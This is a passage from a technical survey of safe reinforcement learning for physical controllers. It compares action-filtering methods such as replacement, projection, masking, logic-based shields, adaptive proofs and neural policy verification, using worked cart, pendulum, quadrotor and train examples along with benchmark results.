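For a proposal of +2, projection returns 0. The constraint can come from an invariant set, as here, or from a barrier function, which is another way to define safe actions. It can also come from a plan, in which case the software searches for a sequence of actions that keeps the machine safe, ends with it in an invariant set, and starts with an action as close as possible to the proposal. If the search fails, the machine continues with the previous plan.

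Projection changes the policy's action as little as possible, but it can leave few verified actions for the next step. After the projected action of 0, the cart is on the edge of the invariant set, and the only verified action at the next step is full braking. If the filter had braked at −2 instead, the cart would be at 8.75 metres with a speed of 1, and the next verified range would be −2 to about +1.1. Krasowski and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the set of verified actions. Small numerical errors at the edge could also leave the optimisation without a solution, so the software still needed a fallback.

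**Action masking** prevents the policy from proposing an unverified action at all. With a finite list of actions, the software sets the probability of each unverified action to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed to squeeze the full action range into a verified box:

executed action = (a − min A) · (max V − min V) / (max A − min A) + min V

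Here A is the full range of actions and V is the verified box. The method requires both to have the same centre. If the cart were at 7.3 metres, the verified actions would run from −2 to about +1, and the largest verified box centred on 0 would run from about −1 to +1. The formula would then halve every action. A proposed +2 would become +1, but full braking at −2 would also be reduced to −1, even though it was safe.

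In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024), Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues tried to avoid this restriction to boxes. They first trained a network to generate all the permitted actions in a state, whatever the shape of the permitted region, and then trained a policy to choose among them. Their method learned better than a projection method on a robot arm and a path-planning task. However, the network can still generate a forbidden action, and guaranteed safety was not their aim.

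Learned components entered projection much earlier. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added a "safety layer" to a policy for machines whose dynamics nobody had written down. They trained a network g on 1,000 runs of random actions to predict how an action changes a safety signal c, such as a temperature or a distance:

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

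Because the prediction is linear in the action, the closest action that keeps c below its limit L has a simple formula:

executed action = a − λg(s), with λ = max(0, (g(s)·a + c(s) − L) / (g(s)·g(s)))

The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. Dalal and colleagues reported no violations during training in their simulated tasks, but they had no proof of safety, and nothing bounds the network's prediction error. The method also looks only one step ahead, so even with a perfect prediction it would let the cart at 8 metres accelerate at +2, after which the cart could no longer stop in time. Dalal and colleagues dealt with inertia by setting the limit a small distance before the real boundary, which works only if that distance is large enough.

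### The benchmark and its results

In both of Krasowski and colleagues' tasks, the controller has to hold the machine at a balance point. The pendulum has two state variables, its angle and angular speed, and one action. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane, with six state variables and two actions, and is subject to random disturbances of limited size. All three methods used the same invariant set, so differences in their results do not come from the size of the safe region.

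Krasowski and colleagues trained policies with five common learning algorithms. TD3, SAC and one version of PPO produced real-valued actions, while DQN and a second version of PPO chose actions from a finite list. They ran each combination with ten random seeds, for 60,000 training steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

The experiments also varied what the learner records when the filter changes an action. It can record the action it proposed, the action the machine executed, or both. It can also record the proposed action and subtract a penalty from the reward to discourage unsafe proposals. Before any penalty, the reward always comes from the executed action.

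No filtered policy violated the safety specification during or after training. Without a filter, the three algorithms with real-valued actions still had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 on the quadrotor after training, while the version of PPO that chose from a list of actions had learned to avoid violations almost completely. The proof guarantees that filtered policies stay safe if disturbances remain within assumed limits, as they did in the simulations. The absence of violations therefore shows that the software implemented the method correctly, but it does not show whether disturbances on a real quadrotor would stay within those limits.

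The filters differed more in how well the policies performed. The table gives the mean reward over 30 test runs on the quadrotor after training. Values closer to zero are better. Each entry for a filter has two numbers, the first without a penalty for interventions and the second with one.

| Method | TD3 | SAC | PPO, real-valued | PPO, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | −0.90 | −0.88 | −0.86 | −0.11 |
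| Replacement, random | −0.19; −0.21 | −0.15; −0.15 | −0.39; −0.28 | −0.13; −0.11 |
| Replacement, backup | −0.26; −0.20 | −0.21; −0.17 | −0.27; −0.31 | −0.34; −0.19 |
| Projection | −0.25; −0.22 | −0.20; −0.19 | −0.31; −0.33 | −0.34; −0.24 |

Replacement with random actions did better than projection or masking when averaged over all five algorithms. Masking had the best reward in the table, −0.16, with TD3, but reached only −0.43 with real-valued PPO. The penalty improved the reward in eight of the twelve comparisons and lowered it in three. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, especially for PPO, where the standard deviation was often above 0.1.

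Filtered policies also earned more reward at the start of training and converged about as fast as the unfiltered ones or faster, probably because they had fewer actions to explore.

Replacement and projection differ more clearly in how often the filter changed the policy's actions. Without a penalty, projection changed 52% of the SAC policy's actions in the test runs, while random replacement changed 5%. For PPO with a list, the figures were 46% and 2%. A policy that needs frequent correction has not learned to do the task safely by itself, which matters if engineers later remove the filter.

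Recording the executed action instead of the proposed one hurt PPO, which assumes its training data come from its current policy. With a list of actions and random replacement, PPO's reward fell from −0.13 to −0.42, and the filter changed 82% of its actions.

Krasowski and colleagues recommended replacing unsafe actions with those of a backup controller and adding a penalty, a simple method that performed well. They advised against projection unless a suitable constraint was already available. They could not say whether the learning algorithm needed a correction to account for the filter or whether a penalty was enough.

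### Why projection starves the learner

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) distinguish two places where a designer can put the filter.

The filter can be part of the environment. The learning algorithm then stays unchanged and treats the filter as one more unknown feature of the machine. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) expresses this by defining a new environment. If F(s, a) is the action that the filter executes, the new transition probabilities and rewards are

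P_F(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, F(s, a)) and r_F(s, a) = r(s, F(s, a))

Alternatively, the filter can be the last layer of the policy. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, and training updates the policy by differentiating through the projection.

The two designs are identical in operation, where the policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it and the machine moves. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same too. The training updates are also identical for A2C, which learns stochastic policies and uses a critic that rates only states, but they differ for TD3, which learns a single action for each state.

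Both designs suffer from what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. For the cart at 8 metres, projection turns proposals of +0.5, +1 and +2 all into 0. All three lead to the same next state and reward, so the learner gets no evidence that +0.5 is nearly safe and +2 is not. If the best action is a gentle brake of −1, a policy that proposes +2 gets no signal to lower its proposal.

TD3 shows where the information disappears. With the filter in the environment, it changes the policy's weights according to a product of two factors:

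(effect of the weights on the action) × (effect of the action on the critic's estimate)

A perfectly accurate critic gives every proposal from 0 to +2 the same value, so the second factor is zero and the policy doesn't change. If the filter is part of the policy, the product has a third factor, the effect of the proposed action on the executed one. For the cart, the executed action is the smaller of a and 0, so this factor is zero for every unsafe proposal.

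When the action has two or more dimensions, the policy usually loses only part of the gradient. If a proposed action lies outside a flat face of the safe region, the gradient vanishes only in the direction perpendicular to the face, so the policy can still learn to move along it. At a corner, where several constraints meet, the policy can lose the gradient in every direction.

The problem is worse with the filter in the policy, because the geometry of the projection itself makes the gradient zero. With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic would also give a zero gradient, but a real critic's errors and smoothness often leave a small gradient for the policy to follow.

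### Remedies and their cost

The usual remedy with the filter in the environment is a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction:

penalty = w · (proposed action − executed action)²

With a weight w of 1, the cart receives a penalty of 4 points for proposing +2 and 1 point for proposing +1, so training again pushes the policy towards the safe range. The critic includes future penalties in its estimates, so the policy also learns to avoid situations that will trigger the filter later.

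When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty can't restore the missing factor. One remedy adds the squared distance directly to the training loss, but this pulls an unsafe proposal only to the edge of the safe region and ignores later interventions. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates all future penalties from the *proposed* action. Its gradient does not pass through the projection, and it can pull the policy into the interior of the safe region.

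They tested these methods on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a robot that navigates between three obstacles, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. The pendulum and quadrotor differ from those of Krasowski and colleagues, so the scores are not comparable. For each result, they did seven training runs and evaluated each trained policy on ten seeds. The table gives the mean total reward with TD3. For each remedy, it shows the reward with the best of four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2.

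| Place of the filter and remedy | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Navigation | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment, none | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Environment, reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Policy, none | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Policy, distance term | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| Policy, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the policy without a remedy did much worse than the other design on three of the four tasks, and several training runs never converged. Adding a remedy made it match or beat the other design. The remedies' results are somewhat inflated because they use the best of four weights, chosen after the fact. Results also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 in the navigation task. Training with the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as long, because the software has to differentiate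 through an optimisation problem at every update.

A penalty raised the reward in some cases and lowered it in others. With A2C on the pendulum, a penalty with weight 0.5 raised the mean reward from −177 to −25 and reduced the average number of interventions from 170 to less than one. With TD3 on the pendulum, where the filter hardly ever intervened even without a penalty, a weight of 2 lowered the reward from −11.5 to −45.5. In the navigation task, where the best route passes close to the obstacles, the same weight lowered A2C's reward from −19.5 to −56.1.

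These results explain why projection benefited from a penalty in the earlier benchmark, but not why replacement did better. Replacement also has an aliasing problem, since every unsafe proposal in a given state leads to the same backup action or the same random draw. Replacement may do better because it keeps the system farther from the edge of its invariant set, as when the cart brakes instead of coasting to that edge. Markgraf and colleagues tested only projection, so it remains open whether projection with a well-chosen remedy would perform as well as replacement.

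## Action filters derived from logical proofs

The filters for the pendulum and the quadrotor each relied on an invariant set computed numerically for that machine. Engineers can also write safety rules as logical formulas and prove, before the controller runs, that a filter can always obey them. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) uses software to check whether a set of rules leaves at least one permitted action in every situation. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a control rule safe for a whole family of machines, and its filter becomes less restrictive as measurements reveal which machine it is controlling. Neither proof involves the neural network. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) note that building a shield usually takes less work than verifying the entire system,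 because it needs only a small model of the safety-relevant parts.

### How a filter runs out of actions

A filter can follow a sensible rule at every step and still reach a state in which no action satisfies it. Take the cart from the previous section, with the wall at 10 metres and two decisions a second. Suppose its filter has a single rule, that the cart must not pass the wall within the next half second. From position x and speed v, an acceleration a takes the cart to x + v/2 + a/8, so the rule is

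x + v/2 + a/8 ≤ 10

Like Dalal and colleagues' one-step check, this filter accepts full acceleration when the cart is at 8 metres and moving at 2 metres per second. At the next decision, the cart is at 9.25 metres and moving at 3 metres per second, and the rule permits only a ≤ −6. The brakes can reach only −2, so no available action satisfies the rule.

Kim and colleagues call a filter that can never get into this position a proper shield. Let φ(a, o, h) be true if action a satisfies all the rules, given the current observation o and a record h of the relevant past. A proper shield exists if

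for every o and h, there is an a for which φ(a, o, h) is true

Rules that meet this condition are realizable. Satisfiability is a weaker property that requires only that there be at least one combination of o, h and a that satisfies the rule. The cart's rule is satisfiable, since a cart far from the wall can obey it, but it is not realizable.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give a version of the definition for systems with uncertain transition probabilities. In their version, a policy that has complied with the shield so far must always be able to keep complying, whatever the true probabilities are within the assumed ranges.

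### Checking infinitely many states

For real-valued states and actions, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver works directly on the formula. Given inequalities between real numbers, it looks for values that make them all true or proves that none exist. To test realizability, the software searches for a counterexample, a state in which every action breaks a rule.

Algebra can remove the need to consider every action in that search. Full braking gives the smallest value of x + v/2 + a/8, so the cart has a permitted action exactly when x + v/2 ≤ 10.25. The solver then only has to look for a state that violates this inequality, such as x = 9.25 metres and v = 3 metres per second. If it proved that no such state existed, the result would hold for all of the infinitely many states, without a grid.

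When the check fails, the engineer has to change the rules. For the cart, the filter can require the next state to lie in the invariant set from the previous section, x + v²/4 ≤ 10. Full braking keeps the cart inside that set, so the new rule is realizable. The engineer supplied the braking formula, and the check confirmed that the rule based on it is realizable. When there are many rules, it can be hard to tell why a check failed. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem.

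Rules that span several steps need linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "next" and "always" to ordinary logic. Kim and colleagues build on a method by two of their co-authors, Andoni Rodríguez and César Sánchez. The method replaces each inequality with a true-or-false variable and adds a formula that records which combinations of these variables the controller can bring about in each situation. Existing tools for discrete logic can then decide whether the rules are realizable.

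### Rules about the past

A filter that only prevents collisions can leave a robot rocking back and forth in front of an obstacle. Kim and colleagues therefore add a rule that forbids the robot from repeating an action in the same place within a certain number of steps.

The offline check may never finish on such rules, because a formula that can refer to the previous value of a real-valued variable, and through it to the value before that, has unlimited memory. Kim and colleagues instead use rules that predict the next value. For a robot on a line, they divide the line into finitely many intervals and specify that if x + a lies in interval r, then x will lie in r at the next step. They also limit the rule to a fixed number of steps.

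They prove that this rewriting works whenever the current state and action fully determine the next values of the quantities in the rules, and that the check then always finishes. The proof therefore doesn't cover random disturbances, such as a gust of wind that could put the robot in a different interval from the predicted one.

### A robot in an unknown room

In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a target in an unfamiliar room with fixed obstacles. It measured distances with 23 laser beams pointing in all directions. At each step it chose an angle and a distance, turned by that angle, then drove that distance.

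This order allows separate rules for turning and driving. The robot may not turn right if any beam reads less than a threshold, which Kim and colleagues calculated in advance from the area the robot sweeps during its largest turn. For driving, the filter calculates where each measured obstacle point will be relative to the robot after the turn. The robot must stop short of any point that lies within its width.

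The simulated robot has no momentum, so standing still always satisfies the collision rules. Under the loop rule, however, the filter keeps a list of recent positions, headings and actions, sorted into grid cells, and blocks any action whose cell is already on the list. If the list is long and the action grid is coarse, the filter can end up blocking every action the collision rules allow, including standing still.

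Kim and colleagues tried several settings without checking realizability first. With a list of 100 entries, the filter ran out of actions in 336 of 500 runs when the action grid size was 3, in 30 runs when it was 5, and in none when it was 30. The offline check showed that even the setting with grid size 30 was not realizable. Observing no failures in 500 runs shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

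The remaining tests used a realizable setting. When a proposed action fails, the solver can return any action that passes, but that action may be far from the one the policy proposed. An optimiser can instead find the closest permitted action, which is a form of projection. In this task, the optimiser minimised the change in the turn and ignored the change in driving distance.

The table shows the percentage of runs that reached the target, followed by the percentage that ended in a collision. Each entry is a mean over five random seeds with 100 runs each.

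| Policy | No filter | Collision rules | Plus loop rule | Plus closest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained A | 87; 3 | 87; 0 | 90; 0 | 92; 0 |
| Fully trained B | 88; 3 | 87; 0 | 90; 0 | 90; 0 |
| Partly trained A | 77; 1 | 76; 0 | 79; 0 | 80; 0 |
| Partly trained B | 85; 4 | 85; 0 | 87; 0 | 87; 0 |
| A without laser data | 22; 78 | 40; 0 | 47; 1 | 69; 1 |

For the four normal policies, the collision rules lowered the success rate by at most one percentage point. The loop rule raised it by two or three points, which is about as much as results varied between seeds. The additions had a much larger effect on the policy that could not see obstacles. The collision rules alone turned most of its crashes into runs that timed out, and choosing the closest permitted action raised its success rate from 47% to 69%.

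That policy also collided in about 1% of runs with the full filter, even though the rules were realizable, because the obstacles were between the sensor beams. If 23 beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring beams are 27 centimetres apart at a distance of one metre, so the corner of an obstacle can fit between them. The proof applies to the sensor readings, so it guarantees a collision-free run only if the sensors detect every obstacle. Kim and colleagues suggest adding more beams.

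The second test avoided this problem because the filter had access to the exact positions of all agents. Four agents had to cross to opposite sides of a flat area, and a single collision ended the run. Collisions ended 34% to 47% of runs without the filter and none with it, while the success rate rose from 53–66% to 93–97%. The comparison favors the filter because the policies had not been trained to avoid collisions.

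In both tests, Kim and colleagues added the filter after training, so the policies never had to learn from corrected actions. Learning from corrected actions caused much of the trouble with projection described in the previous section.

### The cost of asking a solver at every step

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) measured the runtime overhead of an earlier filter of this type in a simpler version of the particle environment, with one agent and obstacles. The filter changed only 5% to 11% of actions, but because it checked every one, it added an overhead of 31 to 40 times. That could be too slow for a controller that acts 50 times a second.

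The five policies in this test were the best of more than 250. None had collided in 100 trial runs, but a formal analysis found inputs for which each would act unsafely. When tested over more runs without a filter, they collided in 0.2% to 0.6% of them.

Corsi and colleagues propose verifying in advance the regions of the input space where the policy is safe by itself and running the filter only elsewhere, which saves computing time. The analysis left about 60,000 potentially unsafe regions, so they merged these into larger ones to make it faster to check whether an input falls in any of them. As with any policy check, engineers have to repeat the verification after further training.

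### Proofs about programs and motion

Feng and colleagues avoid using the solver during operation by proving a simple test correct in advance. They use differential dynamic logic, which co-author André Platzer developed for systems in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments while the physical world changes continuously. Its formulas contain short programs that can set a variable, choose between options, test a condition, or let variables change over time according to a differential equation.

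Their basic example is a train that must stop before a point e on the track. At each decision, the controller may brake at rate B, or accelerate at rate A if a test passes. The train then moves for at most T seconds until the next decision. The safety claim has the form

Init → [(Ctrl ; Plant)*] Safe

Init describes the permitted starting states, Ctrl the controller's options, and Plant the equations of motion. The star means "repeated any number of times", and the square brackets mean "after every possible run of". The whole formula means that if the train starts in a permitted state, it is still short of e however often the controller acts and whichever permitted options it chooses. The proof therefore covers any policy that keeps to these options, including a neural network that is still learning.

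The test for accelerating is

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

This formula expresses the cart's braking-distance check. The first three terms give the cart's position after T seconds of acceleration, and the last term gives its stopping distance.

The proof is again an induction, with x + v²/(2B) ≤ e as the invariant. Because it uses symbols instead of numbers, it holds for every positive A, B and T. It also covers the time between decisions, since the motion in the formula can stop at any moment up to T. The program KeYmaera X checks each step.

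### Proving a rule safe before knowing the machine

Suppose now that the train does not respond exactly as commanded. If the controller commands an acceleration u, the train accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are fixed but unknown. (This φ is a number, unrelated to the rules in Kim and colleagues' method.) The filter knows only that θ is at least some lower bound θ_low and that φ is at most some upper bound φ_high. It therefore counts on a braking rate of just

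θ_low·B − φ_high

The bounds are also symbols in the proof, so it remains valid when the filter replaces them with tighter ones. For example, if θ_low is 0.8 and φ_high is 0.2, a cart with B = 2 has a guaranteed braking rate of 1.4 and can stop from 2 metres per second within 1.43 metres. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the rate becomes 1.85 and the distance 1.08 metres. The filter can then allow the cart closer to the wall without a new proof.

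The unknown can also be a function, such as the slope of the track. Let f(x) be the acceleration that the slope adds at position x. The engineer supplies an upper limit F that holds everywhere and a Lipschitz constant k, which limits how much f can change per metre. In one case study, a train moves at 30 metres per second, its brakes provide 4 metres per second squared, F is 2.5 and k is 0.002. F alone guarantees a braking rate of only 1.5 metres per second squared, so the train could need up to 300 metres to stop.

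Suppose the filter receives a measurement showing that the track is level at the train's current position. Since the train can stop within 300 metres, the slope can add at most 0.002 × 300 = 0.6 to its acceleration before it stops. The brakes are then guaranteed to achieve a deceleration of at least 3.4, which shortens the worst-case stopping distance to 132 metres.

For each such filter, the engineer has to prove that

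- every state inside the invariant is safe,
- every permitted option keeps the system inside it,
- at least one option is always available, which is realizability under another name,
- a tighter bound never turns an acceptable state into an unacceptable one,
- and each formula for updating a bound is correct.

### Where probability enters

Up to this point the argument is exact. The error probability comes from noisy measurements. Suppose a sensor measures the slope's effect as ω, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. An upper limit for f(x), based on a measurement at position x₁, is

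ω + k|x − x₁| + σz

The second term allows for a change in slope since the measurement. The third allows for noise, and z is chosen so that the noise exceeds σz with probability ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6.

Averaging n independent measurements divides the noise term by √n but includes older measurements taken farther away. When σ is 1 and the slope changes very slowly, one measurement has a noise margin of 5.6, which is useless if F is already 2.5. Averaging twenty measurements reduces the margin to about 1.25. When σ is only 0.001 and k is 0.002, a single measurement has a margin of less than 0.006, while including one taken 100 metres back adds 0.2, so it is better to use only the latest measurement.

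Each update has its own ε, which the filter subtracts from a total called the safety budget. When an update would cost more than what is left, the filter skips it and keeps its current bounds. The main theorem of Feng and colleagues states:

If the environment fits the model and a run starts with valid bounds in a state that satisfies the invariant, then every state of the run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the safety budget.

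This guarantee covers the whole run, however long it is. Risk comes only from updating a bound, so a train that has used up its budget can keep running indefinitely at no additional risk. The budget of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, by contrast, permits risky actions. This filter never permits an action that its current bounds identify as risky, and its budget covers only the chance that the data were misleading. If each run has its own budget, the risks add up, so 6,000 training runs at 10⁻⁷ each carry a total risk of at most 0.0006.

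A second learned policy decides when to update and how to weight the measurements. It has no access to the measured values, so it can waste the budget but can't invalidate the guarantee. If it could see the values, it could take many measurements and keep only the most favourable. If each of 20 measurements gives a wrong limit with probability 1%, the chance that at least one does is 18%. For a similar reason, the filter never uses a measurement at more than one decision.

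### Trains, a river and an oncoming aircraft

Feng and colleagues tested the method in four simulated case studies, one in two versions, using the SAC learning algorithm and three random seeds. The table gives the mean reward per run after training. The fixed filter never updates its bounds, although its policy receives the same information. Neither filter allowed any crashes, so the last column covers only unfiltered training.

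| Task | No filter | Adaptive filter | Fixed filter | Crashes in training, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on new tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on new tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

The adaptive filter lowered the reward by 1.3 points on the hilly track and by less elsewhere, with no clear difference on the last two tasks. The fixed filter did much worse. In the bridge task, a robot has to cross a river at night and can locate the bridge only by switching on a lamp near it. With fixed bounds, the filter can never determine the bridge's location with certainty, so the robot waits on the bank until time runs out. With the adaptive filter, the robot learned to approach the river,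 turn on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge.

In the aircraft task, the other plane may or may not be following the collision-avoidance rules. Two independent sources can indicate that it is, and each gives a false indication with probability 10⁻⁴. One source is not enough if the allowed probability of error is 10⁻⁷ per run. Both give a false indication with probability only 10⁻⁸, so the filter can allow a gentler manoeuvre when both indicate that the plane is following the rules.

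The choice of statistical bound also affects performance. On the hilly track, the noise was not normally distributed, and the filter used a general inequality to bound the error of an average. The reward was 7.0 with Hoeffding's inequality and 5.4 with the looser Chebyshev inequality, no better than with the fixed filter.

Zero crashes is the expected result with such small budgets. A more informative experiment raised the budget for the train with the noisy sensor to 0.1 per run. Training then included an average of 124 crashes over at least 4,000 runs, where the theorem would have allowed about 400 or more. At a budget of 0.001 the average was 0.3 crashes, and at 10⁻⁵ there were none. The reward fell only from 10.2 at the largest budget to 8.6 at the smallest, 10⁻⁹.

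Filtering took 2% to 14% of training time, or 0.4 to 2.4 milliseconds per step, in unoptimised Python. This share isn't directly comparable with the 31- to 40-fold overhead that Corsi and colleagues measured, because theirs concerns a trained policy in operation. The methods also differ, in that Feng and colleagues' filter evaluates a short formula and uses a backup action that the engineer has specified instead of searching for one.

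### The engineer's work and the physics behind each proof

Kim and colleagues' method requires less mathematical skill than Feng and colleagues'. In Kim's, the engineer writes the rules and a formula for the next state, and the software determines automatically whether the rules are realizable. In Feng's, someone must devise the invariant and the formulas for updating bounds, and complete any proofs the software can't. KeYmaera X handled 27 of the 32 proof obligations in Feng's case studies automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour. Finding an invariant such as the one for the sloping track also takes insight into the particular machine.

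In return, their assumptions about the physics are weaker. Kim and colleagues assume that the current state exactly determines the next one, at least for the quantities in the rules. Feng and colleagues allow unknown constants and functions, but the engineer must still provide limits such as F and k that are certain to hold. If the track is steeper than F anywhere, the exact part of the proof fails, and the safety budget doesn't cover that error.

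The budget also depends on the assumed distribution of the noise. A margin of 5.6 standard deviations has an error probability of 10⁻⁸ only if the noise is normally distributed that far from its average. Checking this directly would take hundreds of millions of measurements. Sensors sometimes produce large errors, for instance from a reflection or a loose cable. Even one such reading in a million would be 100 times as frequent as the calculation assumes.

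## Verifying a neural policy on a model of the dynamics

Engineers can also prove that the policy itself is safe before the machine starts, so no filter has to run during operation. Such a proof usually covers every starting state in a given region and a fixed number of steps. It requires a model of how the machine moves and a way to bound the neural network's outputs over a region of inputs.

### Bounds through a network

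Many control networks are built from neurons that pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero. This function is called ReLU, with ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Suppose a network with two such neurons decides how hard a cart brakes when it moves at speed v:

b = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1)

The cart brakes in proportion to its speed, up to a maximum of 1 metre per second squared. The proof must show that b is never negative for speeds from 0 to 2 metres per second, since a negative b would speed the cart up.

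The simplest method works layer by layer, computing interval bounds, which are the lowest and highest values each neuron can take. The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are sound but too loose to prove the claim. The true range is 0 to 1, and an output of −1 would require the speed to be 0 in the first neuron and 2 in the second at the same time.

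Linear bounds avoid this by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the input. In this range, the first neuron equals v. The second has a kink at v = 1, but it never rises above the line v/2 or falls below the line v − 1. So

b ≥ v − v/2 = v/2 ≥ 0 and b ≤ v − (v − 1) = 1

which proves the claim. These bounds happen to be exact. In a larger network, the lines leave a gap at many of the kinks, and the gaps add up.

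A verifier can build such lines forward from the input or backward from the output. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) explains that the forward method approximates each layer without regard to later ones, so errors accumulate. The backward method takes the later layers into account and often gives much tighter bounds with moderate extra computation. In the example, the output subtracts the second neuron, so a backward pass needs only that neuron's upper line for the lower bound on b.

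If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases. The second neuron is always 0 below 1 metre per second and always v − 1 above it. The network is a straight line in each case, so linear bounds are exact there. Splitting every undecided neuron eventually answers any such question, but 30 undecided neurons can produce more than a billion cases. Marzari and colleagues note that verification is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

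### From one decision to many steps

At each step of a run, the software bounds the policy's action, then uses the dynamics model to bound the next state. If the cart makes two decisions a second, its next speed is v − b/2. The true range of speeds shrinks from 0–2 metres per second to 0–1.5 after one step, 0–1 after two and 0–0.5 after three.

If the software passes on only the ranges of v and b, it must allow for a cart that moves at 2 without braking and for one that stands still and brakes fully, although the policy does neither. The enclosure is then −0.5 to 2 after one step and −1.5 to 2 after three, so it grows while the true range shrinks. The linear bound b ≥ v/2 keeps v and b connected and gives the correct upper limit of 1.5 after the first step.

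The enclosure also grows because of its shape. Suppose the true set of states is a square that turns by 45 degrees at each step without changing size, and the software stores it as an upright box. Each new box must contain the previous box after it has turned, which makes it about 1.41 times as wide, so after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the square. Manganaris and colleagues report that early combinations of network verifiers with tools for dynamical systems often had large over-approximation errors.

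Shen and Chou describe the reachable set with a polynomial plus an interval that covers the remaining error, and they carry linear relationships through the network and the equations of motion. They also train the networks to have small reachable sets. Their planner worked on simulated quadrotors and on a task of pushing a T-shaped object, the latter in simulation and on hardware. They tested the method on systems with up to 72 dimensions.

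### Training a policy for a longer proof

A policy that behaves well can still be hard to verify, because ordinary training does not keep its enclosures small. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) included the verifier's bounds in training. Their dynamics model is also a small ReLU network, so a 50-step run is one very deep network with 50 copies of the policy and 50 of the model. They aimed to maximize reward while keeping the first K steps provably safe from every state in the starting region.

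Training begins with a one-step proof and lengthens the horizon gradually, a schedule known as a curriculum. In phase k, the software divides the starting region into cells, computes where each cell can lead after k steps, and finds the enclosures that overlap an unsafe region. It then adds a penalty for the overlap. If an obstacle occupies the stretch from 3 to 4 metres and the enclosure runs from 2.5 to 3.2, the penalty is

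(3.2 − 3) × (4 − 2.5) = 0.3

and it falls to zero once the enclosure is clear of the obstacle. The ends of the enclosure depend on the policy's weights through formulas that the software can differentiate, so training can shift or shrink the enclosure directly.

The policy may become unsafe at step 10 as it learns to be safe at step 20. The software therefore stores the cells that came close to a violation in earlier phases and keeps training on them.

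Long horizons also use a lot of memory, because training must differentiate through every copy of the two networks. Wu and colleagues used incremental verification, which computes a box of possible states at an intermediate step and starts the next few steps from that box. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, this cut the time for 20 training epochs on one cell from 152 to 20 seconds at a horizon of 20 steps. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, it cut the time from 404 to 50 seconds at a horizon of 8 steps. Each new box discards the relationships between state variables, which loosens the bounds, but training partly compensates by tightening them.

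The software extends its lookahead by several steps at a time. If it added only one, the policy could end up safe up to step k but leave the drone near an obstacle and flying towards it, so that no small change would make step k + 1 safe.

Even after this training, the verifier may fail to prove some starting cells safe. The software groups these cells by the rule that runs starting in them might break, trains a separate copy of the policy for each group, and repeats this until every cell has a verified controller. At the start of a run, the machine looks up the controller for its starting state. One controller was enough for lane following, but the planar quadrotor needed four with fixed obstacles and two with moving ones. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, a single controller covered only 74.7% of the starting region.

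The table compares the results with those of six other safe-learning methods. The verified horizon is the number of steps for which the proof covers the entire starting region.

| Task | State variables | Verified steps | Best other method | Reward | Reward, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 326 to 383 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 287 to 393 |
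| Planar quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 339 to 411 |
| Planar quadrotor, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 362 to 374 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 79 to 145 |

The verified policy lost much reward only in lane following. In that task, the verifier could prove the other methods' policies safe for 80 steps from 88.5% to 99.8% of the starting region, but their verified horizons were only 7 or 8 steps because a verified horizon must hold for the whole region. On the planar quadrotor, the verifier could not prove most of the other policies safe for 50 steps from any part of the region.

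A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the proofs cover one second of flight in two dimensions and 0.3 seconds in three. The starting region for the three-dimensional task is also small, a box of 1 by 0.2 by 0.2 metres in which the drone is almost level and at rest.

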